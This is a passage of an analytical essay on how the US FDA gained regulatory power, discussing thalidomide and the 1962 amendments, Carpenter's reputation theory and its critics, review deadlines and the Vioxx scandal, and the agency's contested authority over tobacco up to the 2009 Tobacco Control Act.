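Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had spent more than two years holding hearings on the drug industry, at first mainly about high prices. His bill would have required companies to prove through controlled trials that a drug worked, and included measures to increase price competition. The FDA had helped draft the reform. In the summer of 1962, Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill at a secret meeting he knew nothing about.

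A few weeks later one of his aides told a *Washington Post* reporter about Kelsey. The paper gave the story to Morton Mintz, who had never written about medicines. Mintz recalls in *Nieman Reports* that his editor wanted someone "with a capacity for outrage". His article appeared on the front page on July 15 under the headline "'Heroine' of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". A Senate hearing about two weeks later revealed that Merrell had given away 2.5 million pills.

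In August President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. The list of that year's recipients had already come out, and she later learned that Kefauver's group had put her name forward at the last minute. Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris amendments unanimously in October but left out the proposals on prices, which the industry disliked far more than having to prove that its drugs worked.

Carpenter calls the newspaper story a "carefully timed leak", and the evidence for this is strong because Mintz himself says where it came from. However, the people who timed it worked for a senator. The FDA reviewed the drug carefully, confirmed the details to Mintz and had already worked on the bill, but it did not plan the publicity as it had in 1937. The episode supports Carpenter's claim about the agency's allies more than his claim about the agency itself.

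The amendments also fit the thalidomide case rather badly. The drug worked well as a sedative, so a rule requiring proof of effectiveness might not have stopped it, and reviewers had kept it off the market under their existing powers. Charles Hooper and David Henderson make this point in an essay quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, and they conclude that lawmakers used the tragedy as an excuse. Whatever one thinks of the law, public alarm can explain why Congress acted in October 1962, but not why it required proof of effectiveness. That requirement came from Kefauver's bill, which he had written before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

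The 1938 act is a better case for the opposite view. The 1933 bill had not required safety tests before sale, and adding that requirement was an obvious response to the elixir deaths. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) presents the law as Congress's reaction to those deaths, and it is right about the law's most important section. But without the FDA's long campaign, Congress would not have had a nearly finished bill to add that section to.

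A damaged reputation did not lead the agency to ask for more power in either case. Nobody could reasonably blame the FDA for the elixir, because it had no authority to keep such a drug off the market, and its officials had already wanted a new law for four years. In 1962 Congress rewarded the agency for being vigilant. Both episodes support Carpenter's claim that politicians give power to an agency they admire. They offer less support for the idea that officials seek new authority because they feel threatened, though what the FDA did next about clinical trials may be an exception.

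### More than the statute said

In 1937 the FDA had only weak directive power. It gained gatekeeping power in 1938, and the 1962 amendments strengthened that power. Drugs were no longer approved automatically when the review period ended, so a company had to wait for the agency to approve its drug.

This sort of power can have large effects with little visible activity. Carpenter points out in his draft introduction that the FDA has fewer resources than most government agencies, but its veto lets it influence research, advertising and medical practice. Companies try to guess what its reviewers will want. As he told Pharmaceutical Executive, a firm may abandon a promising drug halfway through testing because it expects a refusal, and the news rarely reports it. Whittington gives the later example of Genentech, a biotechnology company whose shares lost a quarter of their value overnight in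 1987 on a suggestion that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about its first major drug.

The FDA's 1963 rules on investigational drugs, those it had not yet approved, extended its control to drug testing. Before starting human trials, a company had to send the agency its chemical data and animal studies, a plan for the trials, and the names and qualifications of the doctors who would run them. It then had to report at least once a year, and immediately if alarming side effects appeared. The doctors had to promise to keep proper records and obtain their patients' consent. Senator Jacob Javits had written the consent requirement into the 1962 law after it emerged that many women had taken thalidomide without knowing it was unapproved. Kelsey took charge of the new branch for investigational drugs, which had about a dozen physicians and began with two or three hundred drugs.

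These rules addressed the weakness that thalidomide had exposed, the uncontrolled distribution of a drug in the name of research. They are the best sign from this period that officials were responding to a threat. But a reviewer who only wanted to protect patients would have made much the same rules, so they are weak evidence of the officials' motives.

Officials also established the three phases of clinical trials. Broadly, researchers first give a drug to a few people to learn about its safety and dose, then try it in a limited group of patients, and finally run larger trials to confirm that it works and find less common side effects. None of these phases came from the statute, so they are a clear example of the agency's conceptual power.

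The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, but left the FDA to decide what counted as such evidence. Its officials increasingly expected randomized trials, in which patients are assigned by chance to receive the drug, a placebo or another treatment. Some companies had begun running such trials before 1962, as Asterisk's reviewer notes, but the FDA's demands made them standard. The reviewer thinks this sped up progress, since drug companies adopted good methods far more quickly than the rest of medicine did.

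The new standard also applied to drugs already on sale. Between 1938 and 1962 the FDA had let thousands of products onto the market on evidence of safety alone. It had far too few staff to review them all, and in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body, to judge whether roughly 4,000 of them worked. The agency later withdrew many that did not. The Academy's backing probably made it easier to take away medicines that doctors had prescribed for years.

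A determined court or Congress could have stopped much of this. Asterisk's reviewer reports that judges instead deferred to the FDA and repeatedly ruled in its favor. By the end of the 1960s the agency was, in Carpenter's judgement, among the most admired public organizations in the world, and its critics were divided.

### What Carpenter's reviewers made of it

Whittington accepts most of the history but interprets it less favorably to the FDA. He argues that its officials exploited successive crises to extend their power, and he sees the agency's later attempt to regulate cigarettes as another example. Carpenter rejects the idea of a power-hungry FDA, but both describe largely the same events, and those events can't show which motive officials had.

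Henry Miller, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, praised the book's "superb historical scholarship" but found it less helpful on what motivates regulators. He thinks officials want new responsibilities, bigger budgets and larger staffs, much as Niskanen does. The FDA did grow later, but when Kelsey arrived in 1960, twenty-two years after the agency had gained control over every new drug, it had only twelve or thirteen medical officers to review applications, and some of them worked half-time. If officials had wanted gatekeeping power to get more money, they had received little by then. They may still have been trying, since Congress sets the budget.

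Miller also questions whether the FDA's work is as distinctive as the theory requires. Between 1992 and 1994 the agency paid a nonprofit contractor to review five requests to change or add to existing applications, and the contractor reached the same conclusion as FDA staff in all five. Each review took two to four months and cost no more than $70,000. Five reviews are a small sample, and companies would probably have trusted the results less if the FDA had not made the final decision.

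Marcia Angell, a physician and critic of the drug industry, complained that Carpenter had neglected the central problem of how to free drug reviewers from industry influence. He replied that he wanted to understand the FDA as it was before saying what it ought to be.

### The drugs that never appeared

The most serious objection to the 1962 law came from economists, who argued that it had kept useful medicines from patients. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman reported that American companies had introduced about 40 new chemical compounds a year as medicines between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the market to estimate that the number would have stayed roughly the same without the law, so he blamed the law for practically the whole decline. He also found little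 sign that it had saved patients much money by removing useless drugs. Overall, he thought the law had cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

Defenders of the law replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been close copies of existing ones. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Something other than American law therefore caused a good part of the fall. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries, for example. But the gap between the two countries suggests that Peltzman was at least partly right. Counting new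 drugs does not show how many patients were better or worse off.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who otherwise greatly admired *Reputation and Power*, wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* that Carpenter was "overly dismissive" of the related argument about drug lag, the delay before Americans could get medicines already on sale in Europe. But Carpenter's account of how the agency behaves holds up well against the economists' criticism, because the public rarely blames an agency for the lack of a drug that nobody developed. Carpenter says complaints about drug lag did far less to change the FDA than the later protests of AIDS and cancer patients, who knew which drugs they were waiting for.

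## Faster approvals, the Vioxx failure and the 2007 drug safety law

In the 1980s, people with cancer and AIDS began to accuse the FDA of letting them die while it waited for better data. They attacked its moral reputation because they thought its caution was cruel to patients who had no other treatment. In October 1988, AIDS activists blockaded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland.

The agency had already begun to make concessions. In 1987 it approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, based on a single controlled trial, and issued rules letting companies give promising experimental drugs to seriously ill patients outside a trial. From 1992 it also approved some drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as tumour size, that researchers can collect much sooner than survival data. Patients eventually gained a formal role as well. *FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient* (Grossman,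 2015) describes them joining the agency's private discussions with manufacturers and often voting on its advisory committees.

According to Asterisk, Carpenter thinks the FDA responded tactfully to a new audience while preserving its principles and its power, rather than simply surrendering. This seems about right, because the agency kept requiring controlled trials. The activists were divided over how far to push. If dying patients could get any drug they wanted, few would join a trial in which they might receive a placebo, and nobody would learn which drugs worked.

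### Review deadlines

Much of the delay came from a lack of staff. A 1992 law introduced user fees for drug companies, and in return the FDA agreed to target times for its decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months in 1997 and kept a 6-month deadline for priority drugs. The FDA promised to meet these deadlines for 90% of new drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law obliged the FDA to meet the deadlines, but the fees expired every five years unless Congress renewed them, so the agency risked losing income if it was slow.

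At first the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs. Congress later let it use some of them to monitor drugs already on sale, but only for three years after each approval. Bruce Psaty, a professor of medicine, told senators in 2005 that more than 1,000 people in the Office of New Drugs reviewed a few dozen products a year. The Office of Drug Safety had 109 people to monitor the thousands of products already on the market (California Healthline, *Top FDA Official Testifies That Agency Requires No New Authority*).

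In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. They collected the approval times of all the new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and found that after 1992 approvals bunched in the last weeks before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadline with drugs approved at other times. For drugs approved just before the deadline, the odds that the company would later withdraw the drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind, were about 4.4 times as high. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

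Drugs that took even longer to review had fewer safety problems than those approved just before the deadline. They should have been at least as dangerous if the last-minute approvals were simply drugs that had worried reviewers and so taken longer. FDA staff disputed the study, saying it had classified some of the drugs wrongly. Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis in 2012 and still found more safety problems among the last-minute approvals. The deadlines probably did some harm, though it is hard to say how much, and the study did not count the patients who benefited from getting good drugs earlier.

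### Vioxx

Merck, a large American drug company, sold Vioxx as an arthritis painkiller that would be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The company applied for approval in November 1998, and the FDA granted it the following May, just inside the six-month deadline.

David Graham, a researcher in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, later listed the warning signs for the Senate Finance Committee (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He said that a Merck study from before Vioxx was approved had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack at a low dose. In November 2000 a Merck trial called VIGOR found five times the risk at a high dose. Merck replied that Vioxx looked dangerous only because naproxen, which the other patients in the trial took, protected the heart. In 2002 another study found that naproxen had no effect on heart attacks.

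The FDA changed the label in April 2002, about 18 months after VIGOR, but did not put the heart risk in the "Warnings" section. Doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before.

Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told the Senate's health committee in 2005 that laboratory data had suggested Vioxx might cause heart problems, so reviewers had looked very carefully for them before approving the drug and had found none. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with Graham's account of the early study unless the reviewers thought its result too uncertain to count.

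Graham meanwhile spent nearly three years on a study with Kaiser Permanente, a health care organization in California. The study used the records of 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 had taken its main competitor, Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Compared with Celebrex, high doses of Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death by a factor of 3.7, and low doses raised it by a factor of 1.5.

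When Graham prepared to present these results in August 2004, his managers pressed him to change his conclusions. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested in an email that he do so because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. That month the agency approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. At a meeting on September 22, a senior manager called his study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew the drug eight days later, after another of its trials showed that Vioxx doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke in people who took it for more than 18 months.

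In November Graham told the senators that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30 to 40% of the victims had probably died, which would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. He calculated the range of cases by applying the risks in two Merck trials to the whole country's use of the drug. His own Kaiser study gave a much lower estimate, nearly 28,000 cases. That estimate is probably too low, because it compares Vioxx with Celebrex, and an FDA advisory committee concluded a few months later that the whole class of drugs they belong to raises the risk. The higher range assumes that ordinary patients faced the same added danger as the people in the trials, which nobody could check. Even the lowest estimate would make Vioxx a far larger disaster than the elixir of 1937.

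Graham said the toll was like two to four airliners crashing every week for five years. He also said that the FDA "as currently configured, is incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx". The officials who had approved a drug also decided what to do when it proved dangerous, and in his experience they usually began by denying the problem. The safety office had no power to act without them. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior disputed his claim that several other drugs on the market had serious problems. Nobody could explain well why the company had acted before the FDA.

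The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 56% in 2004 and 36% in 2006, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Rating the FDA*. Vioxx was probably the largest cause but not the only one. In 2004 there was also a controversy over antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in children, and The Pharma Letter's *US FDA's reputation under assault* reports that in 2006 large majorities of both parties' supporters believed politics influenced the agency's decisions more than medical science did.

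### What Congress added in 2007

President Bush signed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007, three years after Vioxx was withdrawn. Ropes & Gray's *Congress Passes Food and Drug Administration Amendments of 2007* (2007) calls it the largest overhaul of the FDA's safety authority since 1962. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's guide, *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010).

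| Subject | Before the Act | Under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies of drugs already on sale | The FDA could require a study as a condition of first approval, but afterwards could only ask for one | It can order a study or trial to investigate a serious risk if existing reports and monitoring are not enough |
| Labels | It had to negotiate the wording with the company | It can order a change when it learns of a new risk, with time limits for settling disputes |
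| Risk-management plans | It often arranged such plans but had little means of enforcing them | It can require a plan, which may limit who can prescribe or dispense the drug or make doctors monitor patients, and the company must assess how well it works |
| Fines for breaking these rules | None; it could only withdraw approval or threaten to | Up to $250,000 for one violation and $1 million in one proceeding, rising to $10 million if violations continue |
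| Television advertising | It could not insist on seeing advertisements first | It can insist on seeing them and can require certain disclosures, but can only recommend other changes |
| Monitoring | It could spend user fees on a drug's safety only in the first three years after approval | It has no time limit, $225 million more in fees over five years, and a duty to develop a system for finding risks in electronic health data |

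The power to order studies probably mattered most. The consumer group behind Consumer Reports complained to the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, that companies had not started 68% of the safety studies they had promised. The FDA could threaten to withdraw a drug's approval, but the threat was rarely believable when patients depended on the drug and the company was only late with a study.

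The fines look small compared with the industry's revenues. Graham mentioned an earlier drug, Rezulin, that made its manufacturer about $2 million a day while damaging patients' livers, so even the largest fine would have equaled only about five days of its sales. But the Act also made it illegal to sell a drug while violating an order for a study or a safety-related label change, and a company would take that more seriously than a fine.

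All of this increased the FDA's control over products it already regulated but hardly changed its remit. The Act also did not restore public confidence for long. Approval had recovered to 45% in a 2007 poll, taken while Congress was still considering the bill, but then fell to 35%, according to Drug Store News' *Survey shows lack of consumer confidence in FDA*.

### Why failure can bring authority

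There are at least five explanations for why an agency can gain power, rather than lose it, after failing as publicly as the FDA did. Several of them can be true at once, but each requires different evidence.

People may blame the failure on powers that the FDA lacked. The best evidence for this would be a specific step that officials tried to take and could not, and Kweder described one to the Senate HELP Committee in March 2005 (*FDA's Drug Approval Process*, 2005). Senator Patty Murray asked why the Vioxx label had taken so long to change, and Kweder answered that the FDA could not tell a company what its label must say. Merck had rejected many of the agency's proposals, and the agency had rejected most of Merck's. Kweder also confirmed that the FDA could not order a company to run a trial on a drug already on sale.

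This was true, but it does not explain what happened in 2004. By then the new label was two years old, and the officials in charge saw no need for a stronger one, so they would not have ordered a warning that summer even if they had had the power. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* notes that many critics thought the FDA was also failing to use the authority it had. But a legislature can give an agency new powers much more easily than better judgement, and the 2007 Act closely follows Kweder's list of the powers the agency lacked.

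Another possibility is that nobody else has the expertise to do the job. If so, legislators should consider a rival and reject it for lacking that expertise. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican and one of the FDA's sharpest critics, wanted a separate body to monitor drug safety. Kweder argued that judging a drug's risks apart from its benefits made no sense, and Janet Woodcock, the FDA's acting deputy commissioner for operations, said that the people with the necessary knowledge already worked at the agency. Both had an obvious interest in the answer. But Thomas Fleming, a statistician who had served on several FDA advisory committees, also opposed an outside body, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Divided Over Need for Policy Change*, and so did Michael Enzi, the committee's Republican chairman. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety* describes how, by 2007, the proposal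 had shrunk to a new center inside the FDA. The final Act did not create that center, but it gave the safety office a formal part in deciding which drugs needed a risk-management plan.

The explanation therefore fits fairly well, with one reservation. People outside the FDA could detect a harmful drug, since Merck's own trials and a study using Kaiser's records had revealed Vioxx's danger. But they could not easily replace the FDA staff who read every company's confidential data and decided what doctors should be told.

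Legislators may instead need to show voters that they are doing something. If so, they should act while the scandal is fresh and prefer measures that are easy to announce. The hearings fit this pattern, since the first took place within seven weeks of the withdrawal. In 2005 Enzi joked that his rule of legislating was that anything "worth reacting to" was "worth overreacting to", and he warned his colleagues against overreacting. Two days later he said that doing nothing was not an option. But Congress waited more than two years to pass a law, until the user fees were about to expire. The Congressional Research Service calls the renewal of those fees the main reason for the legislation. The House vote of 405 to 7 is also weak evidence for this explanation, because the same bill contained money that the FDA, the drug companies and many patients all wanted.

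The agency may also identify the problem and draft the law itself, as the FDA largely did in the 1930s. We would then expect an official request for new powers and matching provisions in the law. Kweder's testimony looks like such a request, but Woodcock, who outranked her, told the same committee 48 hours later that the FDA needed no new authority. She said the agency would take no official position until the Institute of Medicine had finished a study of drug safety. That report did not appear until September 2006.

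Others had made the case by then. Senator Edward Kennedy had asked for the FDA to have power over labels and trials in his opening statement, before Kweder spoke. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, suggested that legislators consider letting the FDA require studies of drugs already on sale. FDA staff had some influence on the law's content, since the new risk-management plans consisted mostly of things the agency was already doing. But they did not lead the campaign as Campbell had in 1933, and this explanation fits Vioxx worst.

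Finally, abolishing an agency may cause more disruption than repairing it. The evidence for this explanation would be an estimate of what would stop working if the agency closed, or opponents who accept its survival for that reason. Without the 2007 renewal, the FDA would have lost fees worth 18% of its total budget. Nancy Davenport-Ennis, a cancer survivor who led a patients' organization, told the 2005 hearing that faster reviews gave patients time, and her written statement warned against safety reforms that might slow the arrival of new treatments. Even Graham, who called the drug center broken, wanted Congress to fix it. This explains very well why the FDA survived and kept its money, but not why it gained new powers, since Congress could have renewed the fees without adding any.

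The gaps in the FDA's powers therefore best explain what Congress gave it. The new authority stayed with the FDA because the agency had no rival, and the law passed in 2007 rather than 2005 because the fees were expiring.

This is an awkward case for Carpenter's account, in which a threatened agency wants more power and a damaged reputation makes that power harder to get. After Vioxx, the FDA's leaders publicly declined new authority, but Congress gave it to the agency at a time when fewer than half of Americans approved of its work on drug safety. Woodcock may have been speaking for an administration that disliked new regulation rather than for her staff, some of whom plainly agreed with Kweder. The damage to the FDA's reputation was also much smaller among the senators who wrote the law than among the public. In her statement for the 2005 hearing, Hillary Clinton complained of breakdowns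 at the agency but still called it the "gold standard" among the world's drug safety bodies.

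## The FDA and tobacco

For about eighty years FDA officials told Congress, the courts and anti-smoking groups that they had no authority over cigarettes. In 1996 the FDA claimed that authority, relying on words that had been in the statute since 1938. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the authority in 2009.

### Why the FDA left cigarettes alone

In 1914 the Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's predecessor, announced that it could regulate tobacco only if the seller made medical claims for it. The 1938 act widened the definition of a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". FDA officials had written those words, mainly to cover slimming products, and Walter Campbell told senators that the definition was all-inclusive. Yet the agency kept to its 1914 position on tobacco, as the opinions in the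 later Supreme Court case describe (reproduced on FindLaw).

Officials usually explained this by pointing to the word "intended". Cigarette companies said they sold pleasure, and the FDA thought it could not prove any other intention unless a company made a health claim.

Officials also worried that jurisdiction over cigarettes could lead to a ban. In 1964, soon after the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, the secretary of the department that included the FDA advised Congress not to put smoking products under the drug act. He thought the act might outlaw cigarettes, which Americans would not accept after Prohibition. Commissioner Charles Edwards said in 1972 that cigarettes would have to leave the market if the FDA regulated them, since nobody could prove them safe.

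Other agencies' experience was also discouraging. A week after the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission proposed making companies warn that smoking could cause death. Congress responded with a law that required a milder warning on packets and barred any agency from adding to it. In 1975 a federal court ruled that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had power over high-tar cigarettes, and Congress removed that power the next year, before the commission could use it. FDA commissioner Jere Goyan cited the episode in 1980 when he refused a request to regulate cigarettes as medical devices.

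This behaviour fits Wilson's account, since the agency was avoiding a task that would have made it powerful enemies. It also fits Carpenter's, because hardly anyone blamed the FDA for smoking. But if Carpenter is right, the agency's reputation should have been threatened before it changed its mind.

### Kessler's search for intent

David Kessler, whom President George H. W. Bush had appointed commissioner in 1990, began the reversal. Gilhooley (2002), a former FDA lawyer, reviews Kessler's memoir of the reversal in *Tobacco Unregulated*. Kessler wrote that he had not planned to regulate smoking when he joined the agency. Jeff Nesbit, a member of his staff, suggested that the FDA "take on tobacco", and a coalition of health groups petitioned it to do so.

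In 1994 Kessler answered the petition with a letter saying that the FDA would have a legal basis to regulate cigarettes as drugs if it gathered enough evidence of the companies' intent. The agency alerted the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* to the letter. Kessler expected it to force Congress either to support the FDA or to stop it. Instead Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, demanded that the agency present its case at a prompt hearing.

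The FDA's simplest case would have been that companies deliberately added nicotine to cigarettes. An informant had told the agency this and then repeated it on ABC. But Philip Morris sued ABC, which apologized and settled, and Kessler needed better evidence. He hired investigators from the FBI and the Secret Service, gave informants code names and listened in on at least one interview himself.

The most useful evidence was in the companies' own papers. A paralegal had copied documents from Brown & Williamson, a large cigarette manufacturer, and the copies reached the FDA through a source in Congress. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1972 a scientist at Philip Morris urged executives to think of a cigarette pack as a container for a day's supply of nicotine. The heads of seven tobacco companies nevertheless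 swore to Congress in 1994 that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

The FDA could now fit a cigarette into the 1938 definition. Nicotine sedates, stimulates, reduces appetite and causes addiction, so it affects the functions of the body. The agency argued that the companies intended these effects, since any reasonable manufacturer would foresee them, people smoked mainly to obtain them, and internal papers showed that companies designed cigarettes to supply an active dose. On this reasoning, nicotine was a drug and a cigarette was a device for delivering it.

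The law let the FDA regulate such a combination under its rules for either drugs or devices. The FDA chose the device rules because they were more flexible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (2008). In particular, they allowed the agency to restrict the sale of a device that could do harm.

The FDA proposed its tobacco rule in August 1995 and received more than 700,000 comments, the most it had ever received on any subject. The final rule, issued in August 1996, banned sales to anyone under 18, free samples, and vending machines outside adults-only premises. It also banned outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground and limited most print advertisements to black text on white. Adults could still buy cigarettes, but the FDA reasoned that fewer teenage smokers would eventually mean fewer smokers of any age, because 82%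 of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before they were 18.

Kessler considered winning jurisdiction "far more important than" any particular rule. Gilhooley infers that he intended the FDA to regulate adult smoking eventually, and Kessler's memoir mentions discussions about gradually lowering nicotine levels to wean smokers off it.

### Was the agency protecting its reputation?

No failure by the FDA prompted its 1996 claim of authority over tobacco. The 1989 scandal over FDA reviewers who had taken bribes from generic drug makers offers only weak support for Carpenter's account, because a fight with the tobacco industry would have done little to show that the agency's reviewers were honest.

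Niskanen's account doesn't explain the FDA's claim of authority over tobacco any better, because the claim was certain to provoke a lawsuit and brought no new money. Pressure from health groups mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a similar group had petitioned in 1977 with many of the same arguments, and the FDA had rejected its petition.

President Clinton's support is a stronger explanation. He announced the final rule himself, and Justice Stephen Breyer later listed the change of administration among the reasons for the agency's new position. The FDA probably would not have issued such a rule against a president's wishes. But the idea came from the agency's staff, and Nesbit had worked for a Republican vice president, Dan Quayle.

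Breyer also stressed the new evidence of intent, which made the claim much more credible, but the FDA found a good deal of it only after Kessler's letter had committed the agency to looking. The FDA probably acted because Kessler and his staff wanted to prevent some of the more than 400,000 deaths a year that the agency attributed to smoking, and thought they had a chance of winning. Officials who cared mainly about avoiding blame could have left cigarettes alone, as their predecessors had.

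### *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*

The tobacco companies sued in North Carolina. A district judge accepted the FDA's jurisdiction but not its limits on advertising. An appeals court then rejected the whole rule, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court by five votes to four.

At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but not if Congress had already settled the question. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued for the majority that Congress had settled this one. She assumed for the sake of argument that the companies could have intended nicotine's effects, without deciding whether they did.

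Her main argument was that the drug act would have forced the FDA to ban cigarettes. Under the act, a drug or device can stay on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, which she took to mean that its medical benefits outweigh its dangers. The FDA had documented at length that cigarettes were unsafe. The act bans the sale of "misbranded" devices, including any that are dangerous when people use them as the label suggests. The FDA would also have had to put cigarettes in the riskiest class of devices, whose makers must give a reasonable assurance of safety to win approval, and no cigarette company could give one.

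But Congress had decided not to ban cigarettes. Since 1965 it had passed six laws on smoking and health, which dealt with matters such as warnings and advertising and assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale. O'Connor concluded that the drug act could not cover cigarettes, because it would ban them if it did.

The FDA had anticipated this argument. It conceded that cigarettes were unsafe in the ordinary sense but argued that a ban would be more dangerous, since more than 40 million addicted people would face withdrawal and a black market might sell them something worse. O'Connor replied that the act required the agency to judge the safety of the product itself, so it could not call a product safe on the grounds that removing it would do harm.

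She also relied on the history of the six laws. Congress had passed them while the FDA was repeatedly telling it that the agency had no jurisdiction over tobacco, and had rejected several bills that would have granted it. In her view, Congress had ratified the agency's position. LSU's *Reading a case closely* includes a passage in which she added that common sense should guide judges on how Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political magnitude". She did not believe that Congress would have given the FDA authority over the tobacco industry so cryptically.

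Breyer, dissenting, thought that cigarettes plainly fitted the words of the act and its purpose of protecting health. He didn't think the act required a ban, because its section on banning devices says that the government "may" ban a dangerous device. If the act did require one, he wrote, the logical conclusion was that the FDA had jurisdiction and must ban cigarettes. In his hypothetical example, unregulated smoking kills four people in every thousand, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban kills two because of the black market. The majority's reading would stop the FDA from choosing regulation, the option with the fewest deaths.

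He was also unpersuaded by the later laws. Congress had failed to pass bills giving the FDA jurisdiction, but also bills removing it after the agency claimed it. A 1997 law stated that it did not affect the question of jurisdiction. The FDA's old disclaimers had rested largely on a lack of evidence about intent, and the agency now had that evidence.

Breyer is more convincing about the ban, since a law meant to protect health should not force an agency to choose the more harmful remedy. The majority's argument from history is stronger. For decades, officials had kept the FDA out of a dangerous political fight by telling Congress that it had no authority over cigarettes, and those statements were now among the best evidence against the agency's claim of authority.

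Gilhooley thinks that Kessler claimed too much authority and that the Court might have accepted a claim limited to smoking by young people. This seems doubtful, because O'Connor's argument about misbranding would have applied to any cigarette regulated under the act, whoever smoked it.

The decision also made it harder for other agencies to extend their remits. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2022, for example, to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over emissions from power stations.

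### The 2009 Tobacco Control Act

Congress had begun discussing a tobacco law before the Court ruled. A national settlement with the tobacco industry, proposed in 1997, would have written the FDA's rule into law, but in 1998 the Senate rejected the bill to carry it out. Lawmakers later negotiated a new version with public health groups and Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, and introduced it in 2004. The House passed it by 326 votes to 102 in July 2008, but the Senate did not vote on it. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, and President Obama signed it.

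The act put tobacco in a separate chapter of the drug law, with a different test. A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product has to show that it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that the product will help smokers quit against the chance that it will attract people who don't use tobacco. This test is much closer to Breyer's idea of safety than to O'Connor's. Congress also barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright, which removed the problem that had defeated the 1996 rule.

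A new Center for Tobacco Products took on the work, funded by fees on tobacco companies. The act set total fees at $85 million for 2009, rising in steps to $712 million a year from 2019. Andrew von Eschenbach, the FDA commissioner in 2007, had argued against taking on the task, although Niskanen would expect officials to want one that came with so much money. Von Eschenbach told Congress that people might take FDA regulation to mean that cigarettes were safe, and that approving products with no health benefit would undermine the agency's mission.

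Von Eschenbach's concern was about reputation, but it led him to resist a larger remit. An agency whose approval is supposed to mean that a product is safe has good reason not to put its name on one that kills its users. However, like Woodcock after Vioxx, he may have been speaking for the White House, which also opposed the bill.

The most striking rival explanation is Philip Morris's support. In March 2001 the company announced that it favoured a law giving the FDA limited authority over tobacco. It had helped defeat the agency only a year before, so it was hardly giving in to the 1996 rule. Gilhooley notes that the company was developing a smokeless cigarette, which would have been easier to sell with an official judgement that it was less harmful. Limits on advertising and new products also tend to suit the company that already sells the most. Philip Morris's support divided the industry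 and made it safer for politicians to vote for the bill.

The FDA's failed claim of authority over tobacco still contributed a good deal to later regulation. The agency's investigation showed the public that the companies knew their products were addictive and helped to discredit their denials, although private lawsuits were exposing some of the same documents. The 1996 rule also gave Congress a finished text, and the 2009 act ordered the FDA to reissue most of it. Congress had rejected bills to regulate tobacco as far back as 1929, but after 1996 it was choosing between detailed plans for FDA regulation. The Court's decision then made clear that the agency could not regulate tobacco without a new law.

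But the claim did not make a law inevitable. Congress passed the act nine years after the decision, and the outcome also depended on Philip Morris and on who controlled Congress and the White House. If Kessler had never tried, Congress would probably have regulated tobacco later and perhaps through a different agency.

### E-cigarettes

The 2009 act initially covered cigarettes and smokeless tobacco and let the FDA add other tobacco products by issuing a rule. The agency added e-cigarettes in 2016. Congress had authorized such additions, so this one was on much safer legal ground than the agency's 1996 claim. It brought in no extra money because the act fixed total fees regardless of what the FDA added.

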